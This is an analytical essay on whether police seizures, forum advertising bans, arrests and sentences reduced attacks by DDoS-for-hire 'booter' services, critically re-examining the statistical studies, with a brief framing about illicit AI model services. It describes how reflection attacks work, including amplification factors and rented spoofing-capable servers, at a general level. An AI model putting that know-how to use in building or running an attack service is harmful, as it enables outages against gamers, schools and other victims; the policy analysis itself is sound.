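# What action against DDoS-for-hire services teaches about curbing illicit AI model services

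## What are DDoS-for-hire services, and how is the effect of action against them measured?

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a computer or an internet connection with traffic from many machines until it stops working. Booters are websites that sell such attacks by subscription for a few dollars a month. Illicit model services charge for access to an AI model after removing or evading its safeguards, which are the training, filters and account rules that make a model or its provider refuse harmful requests. The two products have little in common technically, but both are cheap subscriptions that give people a harmful capability they lack the skill to build. Police, payment companies and researchers have worked against booters for longer than against illicit model services.

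Action against DDoS-for-hire services, or booters, continues. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a booter with more than 550,000 reported users. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) reports that the department had already seized another of the site's domains in 2022. The data on whether such seizures reduce attacks, and for how long, are hard to interpret without knowing how a booter works.

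### How a booter works

DDoS-for-hire services, or booters, date from at least 2005. Their operators usually call them "stressers" and claim that network owners use them to test their own equipment. Karami, Park and McCoy (2016), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, bought one-month subscriptions from 15 booters and directed the attacks at their own server, which let them trace the infrastructure behind the attacks.

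A customer finds the site through a search engine or a hacking forum, opens an account and pays. PayPal was once the usual method, but the trade has since shifted towards cryptocurrency. The customer then fills in a form with the target's address and the type and length of the attack. The site's front end passes the order to a back-end attack server, which the operator rents by the month. This server sends small requests to many badly configured machines around the internet, forging the return address on each request so that the machines reply to the victim. The replies are much larger than the requests, and they fill up the victim's connection.

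Engineers call this a reflection attack. It relies on UDP, an internet protocol that lets a server answer a request without first confirming that the sender's address is genuine. Karami and colleagues tested four kinds of reflecting machine and found that the weakest multiplied the volume of traffic by 26 on average and the strongest, the servers that computers use to set their clocks, by 603. A booter can therefore run on one or a few rented servers and doesn't need a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The researchers rented two suitable servers for $35 and $60 a month. They needed a hosting company that let customers forge return addresses, and both servers were connected through the same internet provider in the United States. All 15 booters also hid their front ends behind Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from DDoS attacks, partly because rival booters attack one another.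 Booters thus have several possible chokepoints, which are suppliers that many illicit services need and few can replace.

Most booter attacks use reflection. In *Booting the Booters*, a 2019 study, Collier, Thomas and colleagues examined the attack logs of three prominent booters from 2014 to 2018 and judged that over 70% of the attacks in each were probably reflection attacks. Other attacks go straight from the attacker's machines, often a botnet, to the victim. These direct attacks matter more now. In *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, a press release of April 2026, the U.S. Justice Department describes the services it acted against as botnets, and two of the seized sites claimed to launch tens of thousands of attacks a day.

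Entry-level prices have stayed low. Hutchings and Clayton (2016), in *Exploring the provision of online booter services*, surveyed operators in 2014, when entry-level plans typically cost under $5 a month and allowed ten-minute attacks on one target at a time. More expensive plans allow longer attacks and several at once; Karami and colleagues put the normal range at $10 to $300 a month. More recently, NightmareStresser charged from €25 to €19,999, and Greig reports that Polish police arrested the alleged operators of six sites with prices from €10. Few operators get rich. Asylum Stresser, whose customer database leaked, took about $35,000 from some 4,000 subscribers in 18 months. Those subscribers launched 483,373 attacks, at about seven cents each.

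### Customers, operators and resellers

The typical customer is a gamer who wants to knock an opponent offline, so the typical target is a home connection or a game server. Schools are also common targets, especially around exams. Many customers are very young. Britain's National Crime Agency reported that the people police referred to its cybercrime prevention team had a median age of 15, that the youngest was nine, and that the referrals often involved booters. Those figures also cover other cybercrime, and a prevention team will tend to hear more about children than about adults. In the BBC's *Push to tackle online 'booter' services*, an investigator put the sellers' ages at 16 to 26 and said teenagers ran most of the services.

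It is less clear how unskilled the customers are. The National Crime Agency calls booters an "entry-level" cybercrime for people with little technical ability. But when Hyslip and Holt (2019), in *Examining the Correlates of Failed DRDoS Attacks*, emailed nearly 52,000 addresses from a leaked booter database, the roughly 200 people who gave usable answers averaged 7.6 out of 10 on knowledge. People willing to answer such an email are an unusual sample, and someone can know a good deal about booters without being able to build one. Customers' behaviour suggests less skill, because few hid their internet address. When Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, logged visits to booter websites after police seized them in 2022 and 2023, only about 2% of sessions came through a public proxy, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network.

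Some booters take orders on their own website and forward them to a larger booter, which carries out the attack. They send these orders through an API, an interface that lets one program send commands to another. Vu and colleagues could observe these calls because police had redirected the seized domains to a page that the researchers hosted, and the callers' software kept sending orders to the old addresses, in some cases for months. Ten vendors supplied 97% of the 70,500 API call sessions in their data.

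The 97% figure is a slightly uncertain guide to the wholesale trade as a whole, because it covers only booters that police had seized, and only the period after the seizure. One surge of about 500 calls a day came mainly from a single customer who kept requesting three-hour attacks on the same few targets. The researchers also could not be certain which callers were resellers and which were heavy users with an expensive plan. Still, the figure fits an earlier episode. When police took down Webstresser, then the largest booter, in April 2018, a number of smaller ones disappeared at the same time, and Collier and colleagues believe they had been subcontracting their attacks to it. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Evidence based policing (of booters)*, a blog post from a participant in the Cambridge research, puts the number of booters operating just before the December 2022 seizures at 108. Those 108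 websites probably relied on considerably fewer separate attack operations.

### Four ways of counting

No instrument records every DDoS attack, so researchers rely on four partial counts. Most disagreements about whether an intervention worked start with differences between these counts.

The first is the honeypot, a decoy machine that looks badly configured and records attempts to abuse it. A booter searching for machines to reflect traffic will find some honeypots too. When it sends one a forged request, the honeypot logs the intended victim's address but doesn't pass on the flood. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has run a honeypot network called Hopscotch since 2014, with a median of 65 machines, according to Collier and colleagues. They group packets aimed at one victim into a single event, which ends after 15 minutes without another packet. They count the event as an attack if any one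 honeypot received more than five packets, because five or fewer looks like someone scanning for usable machines. A second network, AmpPot, works similarly.

Honeypots miss attacks that do not use reflection, and reflection attacks that use only other machines. The seized logs of Webstresser made it possible to measure the second gap. For three common reflection protocols, the Cambridge honeypots had recorded 97% of the attacks in the logs. They had recorded only 9% of the attacks listed as "SUDP", a method so popular that overall coverage of probable reflection attacks fell to about a third. Honeypots also cannot show who ordered an attack or how much traffic reached the victim, and some of the reflection attacks they record come from people unconnected to booters.

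Network operators' alerts cover more kinds of attack. Netscout, a company that sells protection against DDoS attacks, collects alerts from customers around the world who agree to share them, and Vu and colleagues analysed 32.9 million of these. They include direct attacks and attacks over TCP, a protocol that sets up a connection before sending data. But Netscout receives only alerts of medium or high severity, which may exclude a five-minute attack on a home connection, and the alerts mix booter attacks with other DDoS attacks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) instead studied traffic directly, using five months of data from a large internet exchange and two internet providers to assess the seizures of December 2018, and observed only a temporary reduction.

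A third source is the booters' own advertising. About 70% of them display a running total of attacks to persuade visitors that the site is not a scam, and Cambridge researchers have recorded these totals every week since November 2017. Some booters falsify their totals, mostly in ways that are easy to spot. One counter started at 150,000 instead of zero, another kept rising in multiples of a thousand, and scam sites occasionally add half a million attacks overnight. Collier and colleagues tested the other booters' weekly numbers and found that those of the ten most active varied as real counts do. Leaked source code also suggests that the totals are real, since the counter is normally a plain query to the site's own database. The weekly numbers also fell at the same times as the honeypot counts, and for as long.

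The counters measure orders, which don't always result in attacks. According to Light Blue Touchpaper, a site ranked ninth by attacks per day in December 2022 delivered no traffic in several tests. Some booters wipe their databases, which resets their counts to zero. Others publish no counts, so the series never included Webstresser, the booter removed in the biggest takedown of early 2018.

The fourth measure is the number of visits to seized websites. A seized domain leads to a police notice, and whoever hosts the notice can log each visit. Vu and colleagues recorded 2.7 million sessions between December 2022 and July 2023, nearly a third of them from bots. These logs are the most direct evidence about customers, but they begin only at the seizure and don't cover booters that stayed open. Internet addresses also don't reliably identify individuals, since one customer may use several and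 a whole household may share one. For traffic before the seizures and at other booters, the researchers used figures from Similarweb, a company that estimates website visits. Those figures were lower than the researchers' own but closely correlated with them (0.81).

Sources differ widely in how many attacks they record. Shortly before the December 2022 seizures, Hopscotch was recording about 45,000 attacks a week, AmpPot about 80,000, and Netscout about 100,000 over UDP and 300,000 over TCP. None of these counts is the true total, so proportional changes are a better guide to the effect of action against these services, particularly when several sources change together.

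### From weekly counts to an effect

A fall in attacks after a seizure proves little by itself. Attacks might have fallen anyway, or they might have been about to rise, in which case the raw fall understates the effect. An interrupted time series deals with this by estimating what the earlier trend and the season predicted, and measuring how far the actual counts departed from it. Both of the main Cambridge-led studies do this in a single regression, which in simplified form looks like this:

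log(expected attacks in week *t*) = *a* + *c* × *t* + season + *b* × *D*

Here *a* sets the starting level and *c* the weekly growth. The season term changes with the calendar month. Each intervention has its own switch *D*, which equals 1 in the weeks when the intervention is supposed to have had an effect and 0 in all others. Collier and colleagues fitted the model to honeypot counts from June 2016 to April 2019, with an extra term for Easter because attacks rise in school holidays and the date of Easter moves. Their estimate of *c* was 0.010, or about 1% growth a week.

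The regression is negative binomial, which suits counts that cluster. The simplest model for counts, Poisson regression, assumes that events happen independently and that the variance of the counts equals their mean, μ. Attacks break these assumptions, if only because one customer may launch twenty in an evening. Negative binomial regression lets the variance grow to μ + αμ², with α estimated from the data. Without this extra variance, the estimates would look more certain than they are.

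The coefficient *b* holds the effect, but on a logarithmic scale. Terms that add up on that scale multiply on the scale of actual attacks, so switching *D* from 0 to 1 multiplies the expected count by e^*b*. The percentage change is therefore

100 × (e^*b* − 1)

For the seizures of December 2018, *b* was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.675, the estimated number of attacks was about 32% lower than trend and season alone would predict. Reading the coefficient directly as a percentage would overstate the reduction as 39%. The 95% confidence interval for *b* was −0.469 to −0.316, which corresponds to a reduction of between 37% and 27%.

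### Where the method is weak

These analyses compare what happened with a prediction, because a seizure of the largest English-language booters affects customers everywhere at once and leaves no untouched market to serve as a control group. The estimate *b* therefore also includes the effect of anything else that happened in the same weeks. Collier and colleagues acknowledge that unknown factors could have caused the drops, but they take some reassurance from differences between countries. Attacks on targets in China, for instance, followed a different trend and showed no response to the interventions. Difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one country with the change in similar countries, suits measures confined to one country but not website seizures.

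Seasonal changes make the effect of December takedowns harder to measure. Police like to act then because they expect more attacks over the holidays, but attack counts often dip at that time of year even without a takedown. Vu and colleagues checked Christmas 2021, which had no comparable takedown, and found a significant fall in the Hopscotch and Netscout data but none in AmpPot or the booters' own counters. They concluded that their estimate for December 2022 might be an upper bound because it could include an ordinary holiday dip. Kopp and colleagues found a smaller reduction in December 2018 than the Cambridge team did, and the Cambridge team suspects that this is because Kopp and colleagues measured over only a few months, which was too short to adjust for the season.

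The 2019 study also has trouble separating the effects of interventions from those of Christmas. Its data include three Christmases, and its model has an intervention variable switched on during each of them. A 13-week effect from the closure of a forum's booter section covers December 2016, a three-week effect from a court sentence starts just before Christmas 2017, and the seizures cover the end of December 2018. The model therefore had no late December without an intervention to use as a baseline. This is probably a modest problem for the seizures, which had an effect of a third over ten weeks, but it is a serious one for the court sentence, because a three-week dip that begins a few days before Christmas could be purely seasonal.

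A related objection is that both studies chose their switches partly by looking at the data. Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell significantly below the fitted line, added a switch for each, and then matched the five that proved significant to events in the news, rather than testing each police action from a list. This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a switch placed where attacks are already low tends to come out significant, and the usual tests don't account for the search. Matching is also easy when there are many events, and the study's own timeline marks 15 between 2015 and 2019. Vu and colleagues began from the known dates of the two seizure waves, which is safer, but they also tried different start and end points and kept those that fitted best. The durations both studies report are therefore partly a product of that fitting. The December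 2018 estimate is more reliable than most, because the event was large, its date is undisputed, and the booters' own counters fell at the same time.

Displacement is the movement of customers, sellers or methods to substitutes after an intervention. A customer whose booter vanishes may subscribe to another, an operator may reopen under a new domain name, and either may switch to a different type of attack. These movements affect the four counts differently. Honeypots and network alerts cover the whole market, so a customer who changes booters stays in the total, and any fall is net of such moves. The visit log of a seized site would show a collapse even if every customer had moved to another booter. A change of method is the hardest to detect. After the December 2018 seizures, the honeypot series flattened out, which would have looked like a lasting success on its own, but the booters' own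 counters resumed growing from March 2019. Collier and colleagues attribute the gap to a move from reflection attacks to botnet attacks, which honeypots do not record.

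## How far did seizing booter websites reduce attacks?

Website seizures have reduced DDoS attacks for ten weeks at most. Estimates of the reduction range from zero to about two fifths. Part of the drop is probably an ordinary Christmas lull, because police made the largest seizures studied in December.

Police usually seize a website by taking over its domain name under a warrant, so that customers can no longer reach the order form at the old address. The operator may still have the attack server, the customer database and the list of reflecting machines. In some operations police also take servers or make arrests, but they can seize the domains of dozens of booters on the same day.

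### Webstresser, April 2018

On 24 April 2018 police seized the domain of the booter Webstresser, which had more than 138,000 registered users, and arrested its alleged administrators in Britain, Croatia, Canada and Serbia. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks worldwide then ran 21% below trend for three weeks, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 30%.

The reduction began about two weeks after the seizure, although a booter's attacks should stop when the booter does. Collier and colleagues suggest that reprisals distorted the totals. Attacks on targets in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, rose by 146% for four weeks. But Dutch targets received only about 2% of recorded attacks in February 2018, so that rise would add roughly 3% to the world total. This is too little to hide a fall of a fifth, so the delay remains a reason to doubt that the seizure caused the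 whole reduction.

The types of attack that declined are better evidence that the seizure caused the drop. Attacks using DNS servers, which translate web addresses, fell a great deal, while those using LDAP, a protocol for looking up directory entries, fell only slightly. Booters differ in the protocols they use, so losing one large booter would produce an uneven fall like this, whereas a general lull would probably affect both types.

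### Fifteen domains in December 2018

On 19 December 2018 the FBI announced that it had seized 15 domains and arrested three booter operators. Seven working booters went offline at once; the other domains were duplicates or belonged to booters that were already inactive. The estimated reduction of 32% lasted ten weeks, longer than after any other seizure that researchers have measured. Its size varied a good deal with the location of the target, as did the effect of the Webstresser seizure:

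| Location of target | After Webstresser, April 2018 | After the December 2018 seizures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −24%, 4 weeks | −49%, 9 weeks |
| United Kingdom | not significant | −27%, 9 weeks |
| Germany | −29%, 9 weeks | −28%, 8 weeks |
| France | −22%, 4 weeks | not significant |
| Poland | −29%, 6 weeks | −23%, 3 weeks |
| Netherlands | +146%, 4 weeks | −16%, 8 weeks |
| Russia | not significant | −33%, 9 weeks |
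| World | −21%, 3 weeks | −32%, 10 weeks |

The 49% fall in attacks on American targets accounts for well over half of the worldwide December reduction, because the United States received 45% of recorded attacks in February 2018 and 47% a year later. Collier and colleagues suggest that a large French-language booter market insulated customers in France from news about English-language sites.

They also treat the differences between countries as evidence that police action caused the reductions. For example, the Webstresser seizure had no significant effect on attacks in Russia, which they connect with Russia's approach to extradition. The argument works less well for December 2018. Their discussion lists Russia and France as countries with no significant reduction, but their estimates show a highly significant fall of 33% in Russia. A smaller error is that the British estimate of 27% lies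 just outside its published interval of 28% to 43%. The country figures are probably roughly right, but they can't support much detailed argument.

A more serious concern is that the 32% reduction is measured against a trend line that had been rising for more than two years, not against the level of attacks in early December. The same regression includes a 40% reduction that lasted eight weeks from late October 2018, after a US court sentenced one of the creators of Mirai, a large botnet. Those eight weeks ended almost exactly when the seizures took place, so in the fitted model attacks were 40% below trend just before the seizures and 32% below it just after. The 32% therefore measures the effect of the seizures only if attacks would otherwise have returned to the trend line by Christmas.

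The seizures themselves may well have reduced attacks, and the best evidence is the booters' own attack counters, which don't depend on the regression. The attacks they recorded fell sharply straight after the seizures, recovered slightly and then stayed flat until March. An immediate fall was to be expected because the FBI had closed two of the three largest booters. But for more than two months the remaining booters did not make up the difference, and an ordinary Christmas lull would not last that long.

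### Why a study of network traffic found less

Kopp and colleagues used traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers to test whether the daily average number of packets fell after the December 2018 seizures. They compared the 30 days before the seizures with the 30 days after, then repeated the comparison with 40-day periods.

Traffic to reflecting machines fell steeply. Memcached servers store data for busy websites and amplify traffic more than any other reflector. Over 30 days, requests to them fell to 7% of their earlier daily average at one provider and to 23% at the exchange. Requests to the servers that computers use to set their clocks fell to 40% at the provider. But traffic from reflecting machines to victims did not fall significantly, and neither did the number of systems under attack.

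Those findings look contradictory, since fewer requests should produce fewer replies. Kopp and colleagues could not separate attacks from scans by people looking for usable machines, so many of the requests may have been scans. The drop may also reflect a booter's attack server shutting down or moving to a different host, which can make requests crossing one network fall sharply while victims elsewhere receive about as much traffic as before.

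The Cambridge team attributes the smaller effect to the short run of data, but the choice of baseline probably matters more. Both of the "before" periods that Kopp and colleagues used start in November and fall entirely within the autumn slump in the Cambridge model. They therefore compared one low period with another, and the Cambridge model would predict little or no fall between the two.

The two studies also measured different attacks. In the honeypot data, the December reduction was mostly in attacks that used LDAP, whereas Kopp and colleagues report on attacks that used clock servers, DNS and memcached. Their count of systems under attack includes only clock-server attacks that peaked above one gigabit per second and came from more than ten reflectors. Those two conditions exclude 78% of the addresses that received suspicious clock-server traffic. The attacks they bought on standard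 plans for testing averaged about 1.4 gigabits per second, so many ordinary booter attacks would probably fall below the one-gigabit threshold.

A large fall in small attacks on gamers could therefore leave the traffic study's count of victims almost unchanged. But honeypots cannot measure how much traffic reaches a victim, so the one-third fall in recorded attacks may not mean that harm fell by as much. Kopp and colleagues conclude that seizing the websites did not help victims because the reflecting machines stayed online for others to use. Their data fit that conclusion, but would also fit a real reduction in the kinds of attack they did not count.

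### December 2022 and May 2023

The next large operation covered much more of the market. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. US authorities arrested and charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 US authorities seized 13 more domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

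Vu and colleagues assessed both waves with two years of data from four sources. The table gives the raw fall in weekly attacks after the December seizures, followed by the modelled effect, which allows for trend and season:

| Source | Attacks a week, before and after | Raw change | Coefficient | Modelled change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | −44% | −0.499 | −39% | −62% to −3% |
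| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | −50% | −0.564 | −43% | −63% to −13% |
| Netscout alerts, UDP | 100,000 to 70,000 | −30% | −0.172 | −16% | −26% to −4% |
| Netscout alerts, TCP | 300,000 to 240,000 | −20% | −0.010 | −1% | −8% to +6% |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million to 45 million | −18% | −0.138 | −13% | −20% to −5% |

In every source, the modelled effect is smaller than the raw fall. The difference is greatest for TCP attacks, where the raw fall is 20% and the modelled effect is close to zero. Vu and colleagues summarise the result as a cut of 20–40% in global attack volume, but that range fits the raw falls better than the modelled ones, since two of the four statistically significant estimates are below 20%.

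The honeypot estimates are the largest and the least certain. Hopscotch's interval runs from a 3% reduction to one of almost two thirds. The Netscout and counter estimates are more precise but less specific to the booters that police seized. The counters cover the booters that survived. Two of these, which together reported more than half of all attacks, stayed about the same size through both waves. The counters' totals are also more than a hundred times larger than any other source's, so only the proportional change is of much use.

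The pattern across the sources suggests that the seizures had some effect. The UDP counts, which include reflection attacks, fell significantly while the TCP count did not, and the honeypots showed the largest reductions. In every source, however, the reduction ended within about six weeks. By February 2023 the Hopscotch count was higher than before the seizures.

None of the estimates for May 2023 is statistically significant. Among the honeypots, Hopscotch recorded 27% more attacks than expected (interval −27% to +121%) and AmpPot 33% fewer (−58% to +9%). These intervals are so wide that a substantial effect could have gone undetected. Netscout's UDP alerts and the booters' counters provide stronger evidence, with estimates of +3% (−10% to +17%) and about zero (−9% to +9%) respectively. If the second wave reduced attacks at all, it was probably by no more than a tenth.

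Several factors could plausibly explain the weaker result. The second wave was much smaller, most of its targets had already recovered from one seizure, and all of them returned, typically within two days. It also took place in May, when there was no holiday lull to add to the effect.

### Would attacks have fallen at Christmas anyway?

Vu and colleagues estimated changes for Christmas 2021 that are uncomfortably similar in size to those for December 2022. The last column of the table shows the 2022 coefficient minus the 2021 coefficient, converted to a percentage. For Hopscotch, −0.499 minus −0.459 is −0.040, or a reduction of 4%.

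| Source | Christmas 2021, no seizures | December 2022, with seizures | Extra change in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | −37% | −39% | −4% |
| AmpPot honeypots | +24% (not significant) | −43% | −54% |
| Netscout alerts, UDP | −18% | −16% | +2% |
| Netscout alerts, TCP | −20% | −1% (not significant) | +24% |
| Booters' own counters | −9% (not significant) | −13% | −4% |

This subtraction is only a rough check, because it treats Christmas 2021 as typical and ignores the uncertainty in both estimates. Still, it removes almost all of the fall in UDP or self-reported attacks for three of the four sources. Only the AmpPot data suggests a large extra effect. As in the 2019 study, the model's monthly terms can't resolve this, because the model gives every Christmas in the data its own on/off variable.

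Vu and colleagues argue that the effect was real because the fall in 2022 was significant in all four sources, while the evidence for 2021 was mixed. They add that UDP attacks in the Netscout data reached their lowest level after the seizures and that the 2021 drop was milder. That may be true of the level, but the coefficients measure departures from trend and season, and these show a slightly larger drop in 2021. The seizures of December 2022 probably did reduce attacks, but probably by much less than the raw figures suggest, and one unusual Christmas in either year would change the estimate considerably.

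The Webstresser and May 2023 seizures both took place in spring, which avoids this problem. One was followed by a modest fall in attacks that started late and lasted three weeks, and the other had no measurable effect. Both operations were smaller than the December ones, so these results don't prove that the December effects were seasonal, but they don't support the larger estimates either.

### Ten weeks in 2018, six in 2022

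Collier and colleagues estimate that the fall in attacks in 2018 lasted ten weeks worldwide, and the booters' own counters stayed low for about as long. Vu and colleagues cite that study when they write that attacks in the later case took about six weeks to recover, "about the same duration as in 2018". *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post summarising the newer study, makes the same comparison. The older study doesn't support it, because only its estimates for single countries, which range from three to nine weeks, come close to six weeks.

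If the published durations are right, the effect of an operation against 15 domains lasted ten weeks, while that of one against 49 lasted only six. The gap is not precise, but it would make sense if the number of domains seized mattered less than the share of attacks their services carried out. The FBI closed two of the three largest booters in 2018, whereas the two largest survived the operations of 2022 and 2023.

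Multiplying the size of each reduction by its duration gives a rough idea of how many attacks the seizures prevented:

- Webstresser: 21% for three weeks, or about 0.6 weeks' worth of attacks
- December 2018: 32% for ten weeks, or about 3.2 weeks' worth
- December 2022: 13% to 43% for six weeks, or about 0.8 to 2.6 weeks' worth, leaving aside the TCP estimate

Even the most successful operation thus prevented about 6% of a year's attacks. These figures include any drop due to an ordinary Christmas lull and any attacks that customers only postponed. They leave out any lasting effect on the market's growth, which would be much harder to detect.

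### Seizures since 2024

Police have since made seizures more often as part of Operation PowerOFF, the continuing international campaign against booters. German police took down a booter in April 2024, and in November they took down a platform that reviewed DDoS services. In December 2024 an operation across 15 countries took 27 booters offline, and the National Crime Agency reported that three administrators had been arrested in France and Germany. American prosecutors charged two more people, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *2 Defendants Charged in U.S. Courts as Part of Global Crackdown*.

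In May 2025, US authorities seized nine domains while Polish police arrested four administrators. Several of the four had run sites that earlier operations had seized, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*. This is evidence that seizing a domain without arresting its owner has limited effect.

The largest of these actions took place in April 2026. It involved 21 countries, 53 domains, four arrests and 25 search warrants, according to figures from Europol, the EU's police agency, in The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). Police also obtained databases containing more than three million user accounts, The Hacker News reports, and sent warnings to over 75,000 people. The U.S. Justice Department seized eight domains and searched back-end servers.

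No published study appears to have measured how any of these later actions affected the number of attacks. Vu and colleagues' attack data end in June 2023, and the official announcements give totals for domains, arrests and accounts rather than attacks. The comparison between 2018 and 2022 shows that those totals are a poor guide to the effect on attacks.

It would also be hard to isolate the effect of the April 2026 seizures. Less than a month earlier, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany had dismantled the infrastructure of four botnets made up of more than three million hacked routers, web cameras and other devices. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that officials blamed these botnets for record-breaking attacks. A fall in total DDoS attacks that spring could therefore be due to the seizures, the botnet takedowns or the search advertisements that police launched alongside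 the seizures.

Honeypot counts would exclude the floods from hacked devices, but they would also miss many of the attacks that the April seizures were meant to stop, because the services targeted were botnet services too. An estimate would need network operators' alerts that separate the two kinds of attack, ideally combined with attack logs from the servers that police searched. The seizure of NightmareStresser in September 2026 may be easier to assess because it removed a single well-known booter several months before Christmas.

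## What did closing advertising channels and prosecuting operators achieve?

The longest fall in attacks that researchers have linked to any action against booters began in October 2016, when the main English-language hacking forum banned booters from advertising and selling there. Attacks ran about 30% below trend for 13 weeks, although part of that figure may come from how the researchers drew the trend. Arrests and court sentences have had no consistent effect.

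### HackForums bans booters

Until October 2016, HackForums had a section called "Server Stress Testing", where dozens of booters advertised and customers compared them. The forum's owner, Jesse LaBrocca, earned money from this trade. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) reported that sellers on the forum paid up to $25 for the right to post sales threads, up to $60 a week to keep a thread at the top of the page and up to $200 a week for a banner.

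On 28 October LaBrocca closed the section permanently and banned booter advertisements. He publicly cited "recent events" and the need to keep the forum alive. Collier, Thomas and colleagues later learned that an FBI agent had telephoned him and warned of legal consequences if the section stayed open (*Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, 2021). Sellers of botnets and of software for secretly controlling other people's computers continued to advertise on the forum.

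Allison Nixon of the security company Flashpoint told KrebsOnSecurity that, with booters banned from HackForums, the average gamer would be less likely to come across one and think that buying an attack was acceptable. The forum's booter section had also helped customers find out which booters worked. Booters and their customers scattered to small channels on Discord and Telegram, and no forum of similar size replaced HackForums. The ban seems to have lasted. When rumours spread in early 2023 that booters might return to HackForums, Vu and colleagues found members who were surprised.

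The estimated fall in attacks varied widely between countries:

| Location of target | Change after the HackForums ban | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| France | −52% | 15 weeks |
| United Kingdom | −48% | 15 weeks |
| Netherlands | −35% | 15 weeks |
| Germany | −32% | 7 weeks |
| United States | −30% | 7 weeks |
| Russia | −13% | 14 weeks |
| Poland | not significant | n/a |
| World | −30% | 13 weeks |

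The tables in the 2021 article match the figures given here, but its text gives slightly different ones, including 28% for the world and 45% for Britain. The French result is surprising because customers in France probably had their own French-language market.

### Did the ban cause the fall?

Any of several other events in the weeks around the ban could have frightened customers or operators. On 8 September 2016 the journalist Brian Krebs published details from the leaked database of vDOS, a large booter, and Israeli police arrested its two alleged operators within hours. On 30 September someone posted the source code of the Mirai botnet on HackForums. A week later, police in the United States and the Netherlands arrested two alleged operators of another booter, LizardStresser. On 21 October a Mirai botnet attacked Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, and made Twitter, Netflix and other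 sites unavailable to many people. In early December, police in 13 countries arrested 34 booter customers and cautioned about a hundred more.

The loss of vDOS should have had the most direct effect. Its logs list about 124,000 probable reflection attacks in the 12 weeks to 23 July 2016, or roughly 10,000 a week. The regression implies that honeypots were recording fewer than 30,000 attacks a week worldwide that June. Even so, Collier and colleagues found no significant fall in attacks after the arrests. Perhaps vDOS customers quickly found replacements on HackForums, which would make the later ban more important. But the model's data start only three months before the arrests, which may be too little history to detect a fall.

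The trend line is a bigger problem. The model's 1% weekly growth begins in June 2016, but Collier and colleagues write that attacks in Britain, the United States, France, Germany and Poland were flat until the beginning of 2017 and then grew. If attacks had matched the trend line at the start of June 2016 and then stayed level, they would have been 19% below it by late October and 29% below it by late January, even without any intervention. Much of the worldwide 30% could therefore result from fitting a straight line to a series whose growth rate changed.

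Reports from the time also suggest that the raw number of attacks changed little. Information Security Buzz reported that one internet security provider recorded a dip in November 2016, then a near doubling in December. Richard Clayton, a co-author of both Cambridge studies, saw no real difference from a few months earlier.

An overly steep trend line can't easily explain the British figure, however. It should have exaggerated the fall in attacks on American targets more, because those attacks grew faster in 2017 than attacks on British ones, but the estimated fall was much larger in Britain. The ban probably reduced attacks there, and perhaps in France and the Netherlands. The worldwide estimate is less reliable than the one for the December 2018 seizures, because researchers only began recording the booters' own attack counters in November 2017 and so have no second data series to check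 it against.

### Search results and review sites

After the ban, booters needed other ways to reach customers, and one bought advertisements on Google. Britain's National Crime Agency has since tried to get booters removed from ordinary search results, sending Google at least 25 removal requests between April and August 2024. Vu and colleagues report that booters have almost disappeared from search engines, and that the first few pages of results are mostly about news, takedowns and the law. They attribute this to the removal requests, but seizures also take booters' websites out of the results, and news coverage of police action competes with the remaining sites for places in the rankings.

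Customers also find booters through review sites, which they value because some booters take payment and deliver nothing. One major site listing booters shut down voluntarily soon after the December 2022 seizures. German police arrested two people when they took down the review platform Dstat.cc in November 2024.

No published study has measured whether these actions reduced attacks. They probably matter little to existing customers, who can learn a booter's new address from its Telegram channel. But the operators whom Collier and colleagues interviewed said that most customers buy a few attacks and then stop. If so, the trade needs a steady supply of new customers, and making booters harder to find could gradually shrink it, although such a slow decline would be hard to detect.

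### Arrests

The 2021 article counts 45 arrests in five campaigns between 2016 and 2018. Three of the campaigns, which accounted for 38 of the arrests, had no significant effect on the number of attacks. In the other two, the Webstresser and December 2018 operations, police also took booters offline.

This is weaker evidence against arrests than it appears. Of the 38 arrests, 34 were made in the December 2016 operation, which targeted customers. Only the other four, all in September and October 2016, were of alleged operators. The December operation also took place within the 13 weeks that the researchers attribute to the HackForums ban, so their model was unlikely to detect a separate effect.

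Still, the interviews and chat messages the researchers collected suggest that arrests frighten few people in the trade. Operators outside the United States and Europe felt fairly safe from arrest. Customers and small operators assumed that police had more important targets, and most of them were right, because international investigations are expensive. Many operators also believed, wrongly, that only the customer who orders an attack is legally responsible for it.

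### Sentences

Court sentences show no clear pattern either. The table sets the penalties in four cases against the modelled change in attacks:

| Case | Date of sentence | Penalty | Modelled change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of Titaniumstresser | April 2017 | 24 months' custody, cut to 21 on appeal | not significant |
| British defendant in the vDOS case | December 2017 | 16 months' custody, suspended | −24%, 3 weeks |
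| Operator of LizardStresser | March 2018 | 3 months in prison, $350,000 restitution | not significant |
| Creators of Mirai | September and October 2018 | probation and community service; six months' home confinement and $8.6 million restitution for one | −40%, 8 weeks |

The two defendants sentenced to custody were the two whose sentences had no measurable effect. If severe punishment deterred people, those sentences should have had more effect than the others.

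The vDOS sentence probably had little to do with the fall in attacks that followed it. One reason for doubt is that the fall came at Christmas. Another is that attacks fell more in Russia (37%) and France (30%) than in Britain (20%), where the court sat, and did not change significantly in the United States. Collier and colleagues suspect that some large booters had temporarily shut down for unrelated reasons. The worldwide estimate is −24%, but its published interval of −32% to −25% excludes that figure and appears to be a misprint. The regression coefficients give −32% to −15%.

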